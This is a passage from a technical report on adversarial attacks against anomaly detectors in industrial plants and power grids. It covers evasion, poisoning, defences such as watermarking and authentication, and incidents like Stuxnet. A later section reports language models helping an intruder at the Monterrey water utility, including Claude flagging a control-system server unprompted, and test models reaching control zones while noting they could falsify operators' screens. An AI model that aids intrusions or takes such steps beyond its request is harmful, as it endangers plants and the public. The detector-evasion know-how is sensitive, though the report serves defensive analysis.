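| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| All signals, 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| All signals, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network was almost perfect on the noise it had trained on but often no better than guessing on other kinds. It did best overall after training on the faintest noise, which suggests that a defender should include in training the smallest changes an attacker might find useful. The random forest did better, scoring at least 0.99 in every combination on the WADI testbed. However, Jia and colleagues did not let the attacker adapt to either model.

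Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, describe a model that detects attacks on SWaT with 95% accuracy, a more encouraging result. They generated 112,480 adversarial samples with a gradient method that alters the most influential inputs, added them to 410,400 normal records, and trained three kinds of model on the combined data. They tested the models on 396,019 normal records and 53,900 attack records.

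| Model | Accuracy | Attack records caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, best run | 95% | 34,060 (63%) | 0 |
| Decision tree, best run | 95% | 31,973 (59%) | 65 |
| Decision tree, worst run | 88% | 46 (0.1%) | 84 |
| Random forest, every run | 88% | 0 | 0 |

The random forest labelled every record normal and was 88% accurate because 88% of the records were normal. The near-perfect recall that Mustafa and colleagues report is also misleading, because they treat normal records, rather than attacks, as the class to be detected. Gradient boosting was still useful, as it caught 63% of the attack records with no false alarms.

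Mustafa and colleagues tested their model on the original, unaltered attacks, so their experiment doesn't show that it resists adversarial inputs. The experiment suggests that adversarial samples can stand in for attack examples that a plant lacks, but the evidence is limited because they made the samples from the same attack recording that they used for the test. A stricter experiment would keep some attacks entirely out of the process that generates the samples.

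Adversarial training needs no new equipment, but the plant has to generate fresh adversarial inputs and repeat the training whenever the process or the detector changes. An attacker who knows about the training can look for input changes that it didn't cover. Detectors may also miss the kinds of attack they were trained on. The GAN on the 300-bus grid evaded detectors about 84% of the time even though their training data included examples of its attacks.

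### Rules and physical checks

An invariant is a relation that always holds in normal operation, such as the link between a tank's flows and its level. A rule checker raises an alarm when the readings violate an invariant. SWaT has 23 such rules, which engineers derived from its design. One requires an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the water level in the first tank falls to 500 millimetres.

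These rules worked well against attacks designed without taking them into account. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, the rules caught 88.12% of the adversarial inputs. Of the inputs caught, 71.28% broke the rule that links a chemical sensor to two pumps, while seven rules were never broken. An operator who switched off that rule because it was a nuisance could therefore lose much of the protection.

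Jia and colleagues then gave the attacker a genetic search, which varied the reported pump and valve states until the altered data passed the rule checker. The attacker could not see the rules but could learn whether each attempt broke one. The learned detector's accuracy on the altered data was 39.56%. Its recall was 0.76, so it still flagged most attack data, but it also raised many false alarms.

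The search relied on checking its attempts against the rules without penalty. In a working plant, a failed attempt raises an alarm, so the attacker would need a copy of the rules or a good guess at them. Rules are therefore a better defence than the result suggests, as long as the plant keeps them confidential and watches for repeated violations.

Power grids have a built-in physical check called the residual test, which compares measurements with the grid's equations. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used the fast gradient sign method to attack a learned detector of false grid data. As the researchers made larger changes to the data, the residual test raised an alarm before the attack fooled the learned detector often enough to be useful. The same method easily fools image classifiers because they have no comparable check.

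Later attacks got past both checks by starting from false data that already satisfied the residual test and adding limited changes. But the more often the attack succeeded, the further it usually moved from the error the attacker had wanted to cause. A physical check can therefore reduce the harm of an attack that it fails to detect.

Detectors can also take physical relations as an input. On the 300-bus grid, this stopped most of the older attacks but not the GAN that had learned approximate versions of the same relations.

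Rules need little computing power and produce alarms that an operator can understand. Most of the work is in writing them and keeping them correct as the plant changes. WADI had no rule checker when Jia and colleagues ran their tests, so they could try this defence only on SWaT.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The rule checker looked strong until the attacker took it into account. This is the main reason to test a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

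The two-sensor plant shows how testing only against an old attack can make a weak defence look perfect. Suppose the operator adds a rule that the second sensor may not change by more than 0.5 between readings. The rule always catches the earlier attack, which changed the sensor's value from 4.0 to 3.0 at once. But an attacker who knows the rule would send 3.5 in between, and the attack would succeed if the detector accepts that value too.

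In formal terms, the adaptive attacker adds the defence to the loss:

L = L_detector + w × L_defence

L_detector measures how strongly the readings trigger the original detector, L_defence measures how strongly they trigger the new check, and w sets the relative importance of the two. If the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can use a substitute model or a search, as Jia and colleagues did.

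Zografopoulos and colleagues classify adversarial training, gradient masking and input transformation as static defences, because the model does not change once it is in use. Gradient masking hides the gradient that many attacks use, and input transformation tries to filter out adversarial changes before they reach the model. Attackers who optimise against a particular defence have defeated several of these defences. The risk is greater in a grid because monitoring runs continuously for years, giving an intruder a long time to observe the model.

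A fair test also gives the attacker realistic access, holds the false-alarm rate fixed, and uses several attack methods, including simple replay.

### Several detectors and a moving target

A plant can run several detectors at once, in the hope that readings made for one will not fool the others. Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of falsified readings and gives a false alarm on 5% of normal ones, once a minute. If their mistakes were independent, the results would be:

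| Arrangement | Falsified readings missed | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 72 |
| Three, and any one can raise the alarm | 0.8% | 205 |
| Three, and two must agree | 10.4% | 10 |

Raising the alarm when any detector flags an input catches the most attacks, but it nearly triples the false alarms compared with a single detector. Requiring a majority of detectors to agree catches fewer attacks than the any-detector rule, but it still catches more than a single detector and raises fewer false alarms.

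In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes. On SWaT, most attacks hidden from one 12-sensor detector were also hidden from another with the same design and training data. Three copies of one product would therefore give much less protection than the table indicates. It is better to combine detectors that use different evidence, such as a rule checker, a learned model and a test for repeated or unusually smooth data.

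Zografopoulos and colleagues recommend moving-target defence, which keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The operator can change the detectors, the communication network or the grid itself. One design they describe combines a vote among several detectors with small changes to the electrical properties of power lines. They say this combination needs fewer detectors and less adversarial training than voting alone, but they give no figures.

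In the grid with one unknown and three meters, the readings should be x, x and 2x. Suppose the operator changes a line so that the third meter should now read 2.5x. The true value of x is 10, so the meters read (10, 10, 25). An attacker who wants to raise the estimate by 5 and still relies on the old relation adds (5, 5, 10), which gives (15, 15, 35). This attack would have left no residual before the change, but the squared residual is now 1.52, which is above the alarm threshold of 1, so the test raises an alarm.

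An attacker who added only (1, 1, 2) would leave a residual of 0.06 and pass the check. The change to the line therefore limits the size of a hidden error but does not eliminate it. An attacker can also learn the new relation, so the operator has to make changes faster than the attacker can collect data.

Moving power onto different lines can raise the cost of running the grid, so the size of the changes matters. The changes can also harm the defender. On the 14-bus network, switching lines ruined a learned detector, so an operator who uses this defence needs detectors that account for the current layout.

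### GANs on the defender's side

A GAN trained on normal readings contains two possible detectors. The discriminator has learned to separate real data from imitations, and the generator has learned what normal data look like. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, combined them in a system called GAN-AD. For each new set of readings, it searches for the noise that makes the generator produce the closest match. The score is:

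S = λ × R + (1 − λ) × D

R is the gap between the readings and the closest match the generator can produce, D is the discriminator's rating of how suspicious the readings are, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the two-sensor plant reports (5.0, 4.0) and the closest match is (4.8, 3.2). Then R is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. If D is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the score is 0.95. With the same λ, a normal pair with an R of 0.1 and a D of 0.3 would score 0.2.

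On SWaT, GAN-AD had a recall of 63.64% and a false-positive rate of 0.46%. At one check a minute, that rate would mean about seven false alarms a day, a tenth of the number in the opening example. Its successor, *MAD-GAN* (2019), gives three sets of results for each dataset, each maximising a different measure.

| Dataset and choice | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, best precision | 99.99% | 54.80% | 0.70 |
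| SWaT, best recall | 12.20% | 99.98% | 0.22 |
| SWaT, best F1 score | 98.97% | 63.74% | 0.77 |
| WADI, best precision | 46.98% | 24.58% | 0.32 |
| WADI, best recall | 6.46% | 99.99% | 0.12 |
| WADI, best F1 score | 41.44% | 33.92% | 0.37 |

*MAD-GAN* claims nearly 100% precision and recall on SWaT, but no single setting in these results achieves both. About 12% of the SWaT test data came from attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have 12% precision and 100% recall. The "best recall" setting comes very close to this, as it would flag about 98% of normal readings, or roughly 1,400 a day at one check a minute. No operator could use such a system, although *MAD-GAN* argues that false alarms are tolerable if the detector catches every intrusion.

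The setting with the best F1 score is far more useful, because it would give one or two false alarms a day at the same rate of checking. It also beat an ordinary autoencoder, which scored only 0.61 in the same comparison. On WADI this advantage almost disappeared, at 0.37 against 0.34. Choosing the best setting after seeing the test results also overstates the method's performance, particularly as its recall varied widely from one training pass to the next.

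These tests used ordinary attacks that made no attempt to deceive the GAN. An attacker who trained a similar generator on the same kind of data might evade detection easily, because the defender's generator could probably match the attacker's output closely, making the gap R small. A lower limit on R might help, as a two-sided residual test does, because imitations tend to leave out random noise.

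GANs may be more valuable for testing a detector than for replacing it. A plant's engineers can use one to generate many false readings, run them through a copy of the detector and see which ones it misses. This helps because recorded attacks are scarce. However, the test covers only the attacks the GAN generated, so a detector that does well may still miss others.

### Why retraining on live data invites poisoning

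In their earlier poisoning study, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai cite evidence that a plant's behaviour can drift enough to make an old detector useless, even on the same testbed. Operators therefore have to retrain the detector, which gives an attacker the chance to poison the new model.

Retraining a detector only on data that raised no alarm helps a little. If each round of retraining lets the detector accept a tank level 2 centimetres further from the truth, no single round looks suspicious, but after 50 rounds the detector will accept an error of a metre.

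*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tests poisoning on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The attacker knew the detector completely but could falsify only readings that went to both the controller and the detector. The table shows how many alerts each of four attacks caused.

| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
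|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the plant shut down, too late to serve as a warning.

Poisoning was not easy, though. The controllers reacted to the false readings and disturbed other signals, which could expose the attacker or shut down the plant too early. In tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained. During such a long attack, operators or normal changes in the plant could interfere.

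Kravchik and colleagues tried three ways to make it harder still:

- A lower alarm threshold increased the amount of poisoned data that the attacker needed and made many attacks fail. On SWaT, they could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, but a noisier plant might not have that margin.
- A longer window, in which the detector judges more consecutive readings together, also made most attacks harder. When the window grew from one reading to 40, the F1 score for ordinary attacks fell only from 0.846 to 0.824.
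- Two detectors with different window lengths required 12 poisoned samples for a smaller attack and 62 for a larger one. The more resistant of the two needed only 5 and 8 when it worked alone.

The two-detector result comes from artificial signals and one method of poisoning, so it may not carry over to a plant. An attacker with enough time could also poison both models. The earlier study found that, with no time limit, its methods could make a detector accept almost any attack on an artificial signal.

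A plant can reduce the risk by controlling how it retrains its detector. Engineers can keep an old copy of the detector, compare its output with that of the new one, and investigate any difference that maintenance records don't explain. They can also test every new version on the same stored attacks. These checks delay updates and take staff time, but they reveal slow changes by comparing each new version with a fixed starting point.

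### Authenticated sensors and independent meters

All the defences described so far try to recognise false readings, whereas authentication makes them harder to insert. The sensor uses a secret key to compute a short code from each reading and its time or sequence number, and the receiver checks the code. If someone alters a reading on the network, it fails the check, however realistic a GAN has made it. An old reading that is replayed also fails.

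A message authentication code shows where a message came from, but it can't show that the reading is true. An attacker who has taken over the sensor, or the controller that holds its key, can still send false values with valid codes. Someone can also interfere with the sensor physically, for instance by warming a thermometer. Authentication is harder to add in older plants, where many field devices can't compute the codes, and someone has to manage the keys for the devices that can.

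Independent meters deal with some of these cases by providing a second measurement for comparison. Neither an attacker nor an ordinary fault should be able to corrupt both measurements. Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors usually have the same location, protection and supplier, so an intruder who can falsify one may be able to falsify all of them. A meter with its own communication link adds much more security than another level sensor on the same controller, which adds little.

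For a power grid, the linear model shows how many protected meters an operator needs. A false data injection that shifts the state by c leaves no trace if it changes the measurements by Hc. If the attacker can't change the protected meters, whose rows of H form a smaller table Hₚ, the shift has to satisfy:

Hₚc = 0

If the protected meters can determine every unknown by themselves, the only solution is c = 0, and no perfectly hidden attack exists. This requires at least as many protected meters as unknowns. The 300-bus test network has 299 unknown voltage angles in this model, so the operator would have to protect at least 299 of its 1,122 meters, or about 27%. Small errors can still go undetected within the tolerance of the residual test, as they did in the grid with three meters.

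### Watermarked control signals

Physical watermarking adds a small random variation to a control signal and checks whether the sensors respond to it. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed it in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks. A replayed recording contains the response to an earlier variation, so it doesn't match the current one.

For example, a pump might normally deliver 20 cubic metres an hour. Each minute, the controller randomly adds or subtracts 0.5, and the detector compares this change with the flow meter's reading.

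| Minute | Change sent to the pump | True reading, difference from 20 | Replayed reading, difference from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The detector multiplies each change by the difference in the reading and adds up the results. The true readings give 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. The replayed readings give −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0, which shows that they do not follow the pump. Real meters are noisy, so the detector would need many more than four readings.

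A larger variation makes detection faster but disturbs the process more and wears out the equipment. Some equipment can't produce the variation at all. Jia and colleagues note that actuators in SWaT typically have discrete states such as open and closed, so an engineer could vary only the timing of the commands.

An attacker who can read the watermarked commands may be able to reproduce the response the check expects. An attacker who adds a constant error to live readings will also pass the check, because the watermark is still present. Watermarking is most useful against replay and against generators that produce fake readings without access to the control signals. The GAN experiments on plants and grids described above did not include a watermark, so there is little direct evidence of how well it would work against those attacks.

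### Network separation and safety systems

Network separation limits which readings an intruder can reach. A plant can divide its network into zones, block most traffic between them and send data to the office network through a device that physically allows data to travel only one way. It can also give the detector a separate link to the sensors, so that an intruder on the main network can't alter the readings the detector receives.

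The SWaT experiments suggest that this last measure helps considerably, because attackers hid far more when they could send false values to the detector alone. The comparison is rough because the detectors differed.

Separation makes remote maintenance and software updates harder, and it conflicts with learned models that run in the cloud. Intruders also find other ways in. Stuxnet could reach computers without an internet connection by spreading on removable drives.

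A safety system can still work when everything else has failed, because it has its own sensors and logic. It stops the process when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. For example, a float switch can cut the power to a pump when a tank is nearly full. The switch doesn't use the learned model's output, so an adversarial input to the model can't disable it.

Such a system prevents the worst outcomes but not all harm. In the simulated chemical plant, the attacks ended in a safety shutdown, which protects people and equipment but stops production, and that may be what the attacker wants. A fixed limit also misses slow damage that occurs while readings stay within the normal range, such as damage from slightly wrong chemical dosing. Attackers can also target safety systems. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Safety systems need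 to be separate from the network that the intruder has entered, and changing their settings should require someone to be physically present.

### What official guidance and EU law require

The guidance from CISA and its partners, available since 3 December 2025, is advisory, so operators have no compliance deadline. Two of the risks the agencies identify directly affect these defences: models can drift as a process changes, and AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. The agencies' advice to include poisoning in threat models applies especially to plants that automatically retrain models when they drift.

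Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article names data poisoning and adversarial examples, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to both where appropriate. Systems that continue to learn in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence their later inputs. The article does not prescribe a particular defence or set a maximum evasion rate.

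It also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A buyer should ask for more than one figure because, as the results of Mustafa and colleagues show, a model with 88% accuracy may catch no attacks.

These duties were due to apply to AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by sector, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

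Even then, the Act may not cover many of the detectors in this field. Under its recitals, a component intended solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents would probably be high-risk, while one that uses the same readings only to detect intruders probably would not. An operator who buys an intruder detector can still write Article 15's requirements into the contract.

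## Would it work against a plant in operation?

The GAN attacks described so far ran on recorded or simulated data. The one live trial used an autoencoder on the WADI testbed, a plant with no customers. In the real incidents described below, attackers deceived operators with methods that don't need a GAN: replaying a recording, leaving an old value in place or overwriting a display.

Even if there were no public reports of an attacker using a generator against a plant, that would be weak evidence that it hasn't happened. An attacker can train the generator on his own computers and send the plant only the false values, which may not reveal how he made them. If the false values work, no alarm sounds and nobody has a reason to investigate. Discovery can also take decades. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Kaspersky's industrial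 team, ICS CERT, discusses fast16, sabotage malware from 2005 that researchers made public only this year. SANS, which trains security staff, lists gaps in visibility among the weaknesses still widespread in industrial networks.

In the known cases, attackers managed without a GAN. Those cases also show that an attacker faces many obstacles before the quality of the false readings matters.

### What the attack presupposes

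An attacker who wants to use a GAN against a working plant needs five things.

| Precondition | Why the attacker needs it | What the experiments did |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the control network | The readings travel on this network | Assumed it |
| Write access to readings | He has to replace values before they reach the detector | Assumed it, though some limited the number of sensors |
| A record of normal operation | The GAN learns from it | Mostly took it from a dataset |
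| Knowledge of the process | He has to choose a disturbance that does harm and the readings that would reveal it | Mostly used recorded attacks or a goal the researchers had set |
| A learned detector worth deceiving | Without one, cruder false readings may be enough | Built or adapted one |

The experiments assume the first two. This is reasonable in a study of detectors, but it means that every evasion rate applies only once an intruder is in place and does not measure how likely an intruder is to get that far.

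Researchers have examined the third condition more closely. On WADI, an attacker with about a day and a half of normal data did as well as one with the full record. But the experiment did not test whether an attacker could collect the data unnoticed, or whether such a short record would be enough at a plant whose behaviour changes with the seasons.

These conditions are related. An intruder who takes over a controller may be able to read, record and replace values from the same position. However, plants that are easier to enter are probably less likely to have a learned detector. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) describes many water utilities as small enterprises with little money for security. A plant that has bought a detector has probably protected its network better too.

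### How Stuxnet hid its effects

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed the code of Stuxnet, the malware built to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. He found two separate attacks, which popular accounts often treat as one.

The earlier attack recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The controller's program, the operators' screens and any alarm software all received the false values. The later attack changed the speed of the centrifuges without replaying any values. It suspended the controller's normal program, so a display that took its data from the controller would have kept showing the last speed.

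Each method suited the attack it hid. The speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen reading looks normal. In the pressure attack, the malware controlled the signals passing through the controller and also had to deceive separate pressure controllers. Stuxnet came close to controlling every signal, which was the condition under which replay worked best in the water experiments.

A modern detector might have caught the replay. The same 21 seconds of data would repeat about 171 times an hour, with identical noise each time. A simple check for repeated data could raise an alarm within the first minute.

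Langner infers from how the attack handled the pressure controllers that the attackers knew the plant in great depth. The pressure attack was fragile, because a change in the plant's configuration could have made it useless, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges in each group. A generator trained on an old record has a similar weakness, because the plant may have changed since the record was made.

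The speed attack might have failed because of its noise. It slowed at least 164 centrifuges almost to a stop and then sped them up again, and Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard this. A GAN can't falsify that sound because it doesn't pass through the control network.

Stuxnet's physical effect remains uncertain, partly because nobody has published how many controllers it infected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* describes a major problem that directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. But these centrifuges often broke anyway, at up to 10% a year according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency. So even the best-known case of concealment gives no success rate to compare with the experiments.

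### What attackers have done more recently

Attacks with physical effects are still rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, a vendor, counted 57 worldwide for 2025. Kaspersky ICS CERT counted 163 incidents that industrial organisations publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026, and describes five as attacks on control systems. The two counts use different definitions, so they can't show a trend. They also lag behind events. For example, the Kaspersky list includes attacks in Sweden and Poland that took place in 2025.

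Of those five, only the attacks on US petrol stations clearly involved false readings. The intruders found tank gauges accessible online without a password and changed the fuel levels shown to operators. Officials reported no physical damage, and people briefed on the investigation said the hackers had left little forensic evidence. An operator could have checked a suspicious level by measuring the tank or comparing it with sales, even if the false reading had been more realistic.

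Another group has attacked controllers at US government, water and energy sites since at least March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, it connected to exposed devices with the vendor's legitimate software, and the FBI found altered data on operators' displays. A US advisory on such attacks reported disruption and financial loss in several cases (World Economic Forum, 2026).

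These cases show that people will see, and sometimes act on, false numbers that took little skill to produce. They are poor evidence about learned detectors, because the public accounts do not describe attackers having to deceive one.

### The intrusion at Monterrey

The clearest public case of AI helping an intruder move towards a plant's controls involved language models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations. One target was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The start-up Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos, an industrial security vendor, examined more than 350 of them.

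Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder compromised the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to explore it. Without being asked to look for industrial equipment, Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the control systems and rated it a valuable target. It then researched the product and generated lists of likely passwords. The login attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder entered the control network.

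The models still did much of the work on the office side. Claude wrote the 17,000-line main attack program and revised it when something failed. Dragos estimates that this cut development time from days or weeks to hours. It also concludes that the techniques were already public and that the models added no new capability against industrial systems.

Dragos sells industrial monitoring, so its conclusion that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough by themselves deserves some caution. Its finding that AI added no new industrial capability is less obviously self-serving. Parts of the wider story are also disputed. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, but according to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved.

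The attack failed at the first of the five preconditions, so it provides no evidence about whether false readings would have deceived the utility. It does show language models being used to look for a way in.

### Is process knowledge still scarce?

Some analysts think an attacker's main difficulty is knowing how to damage a particular process. Help Net Security argues that sending a command to an exposed controller is easy, but knowing which command will destroy a machine takes years of experience in the industry. On this view, a GAN is of little use to attackers who don't understand the plant, and simpler means are enough for those who do.

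Two attacks on Israeli targets support this. At a food producer, an intruder changed the valve settings of a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, and the repair took most of a week. He did not need to falsify readings convincingly, because the damage was done before concealment could matter. The second attack used ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, which failed because a programming error made it delete itself. According to the security vendor Darktrace, its developers had finished the part that spreads on USB drives but not the part that would have changed the plant's settings. Kaspersky ICS CERT calls many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

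The opposing view is that AI is making this knowledge easier to acquire. The most authoritative support comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning about attacks on industrial controllers from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). They state that attackers are using AI to write attack scripts, which dramatically reduces the expertise and time they need. The agencies judge that the attackers are still mostly gathering information and preparing. They have no commercial interest in the claim, but their finding concerns the skill to attack a controller, which is different from understanding the process it runs.

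In a test, the consultancy Booz Allen gave AI models access to an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant's network, with real controllers and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight attack goals after being given only the network's boundaries. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. One model also identified that it could send real commands while falsifying the operators' screens.

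If these results carry over to real plants, AI could supply the first two preconditions, entry and write access. But moving a robotic arm requires much less process knowledge than, for example, slowly spoiling a chemical treatment without raising suspicion. The account of the test also does not describe a machine-learning detector for process anomalies. Booz Allen sells security services, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

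A study by the security vendor Frenos tested planning more directly. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. On the strictest measure, complete success, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, which draws on reporting by Axios, gives rates of only 17.9% to 31.9% for the three most capable models. Frenos supplied the information about the targets. It acknowledged that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, and the same two gaps separate the GAN experiments from a real attack.

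*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) likewise reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. Some vendors' claims are much less careful. In WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the head of Red Sift, a cybersecurity firm, says that generative AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero", although the attacker in the case he was discussing failed to get past a login page.

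Much of the disagreement comes from not separating general knowledge of a process from knowledge of a particular plant. A language model can explain in general how a dosing system works, and an analyst quoted in a TechTarget article worries that attackers can feed it public drawings and manuals. But it can't supply a particular plant's limits or sensor wiring unless someone obtains those details. The same article cites a 2026 Dragos report that describes several groups collecting such information by stealing configuration files and alarm data and studying how plants control their processes.

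The 2026 evidence indicates that AI has made it easier to break into office networks, find the control systems and write scripts for controllers. Laboratory tests suggest that general process knowledge is also getting easier to obtain, but these incidents do not yet show an attacker using AI to work out how to damage a particular plant.

Easier access to process knowledge would also help the simpler attacks first. A GAN is worth using only when the plant has a learned detector, the attacker controls some but not all of the readings, and the harm takes long enough that the attacker must stay hidden. Feng and colleagues' attack on the SWaT dosing system was closest to this case, but even there the researchers, not the GAN, supplied the process knowledge.

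### What a field trial would need to measure

A trial at a working plant would first have to measure how often false alarms occur in normal operation. The two false alarms in the seven-hour WADI run would amount to about seven a day, but two events are too few for a reliable rate, and seven hours is too short to cover a change of season, a holiday or a major repair. Several months of normal operation would give a much better estimate.

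The number of attacks matters just as much. Suppose a detector misses all n concealed attacks in a trial. If the attacks are independent and typical, the highest detection rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks, all missed | Highest detection rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

By this formula, the detector in the WADI trial, which missed all five concealed attacks, might still catch almost half of such attacks in the long run. To support a claim that at least 95% of such attacks escape detection, researchers would need 59 in a row to go undetected.

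For each attack, researchers should record the time until the first alarm and the physical state of the plant at that moment. An alarm after two minutes may prevent an overflow, while one after two hours may come too late, even if the share of flagged readings is the same. Researchers have to measure the plant's true state with an instrument the attacker can't reach. The trial also has to include the change from false readings back to true ones.

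Operators might ignore a correct alarm after a week of false ones. A strange-sounding pump or a customer complaint might also alert them to a problem that the detector missed. Researchers could study how operators respond by using a training simulator and not telling them when an attack will come.

Nobody should send false readings to the controllers of a plant that people depend on. Researchers could more safely feed the live readings to a second copy of the detector and falsify only what that copy receives, so that the controllers and operators still see the true readings. Since there would be no real attack to hide, the researchers could test whether a generator can conceal ordinary disturbances, such as a pump failure or a flushed pipe. This would measure false alarms, missed deadlines and concealment under real conditions. It couldn't show how the controllers would react to false values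 or how much damage would follow, which would still require a testbed.

The same trial should include replayed, frozen and unaltered readings for comparison. Researchers should also leave the generator unchanged for several months and then repeat the test, because a plant's normal behavior drifts. If the false readings stop working after a few weeks, the attacker needs continued access to fresh data, which gives the defender more chances to find him.
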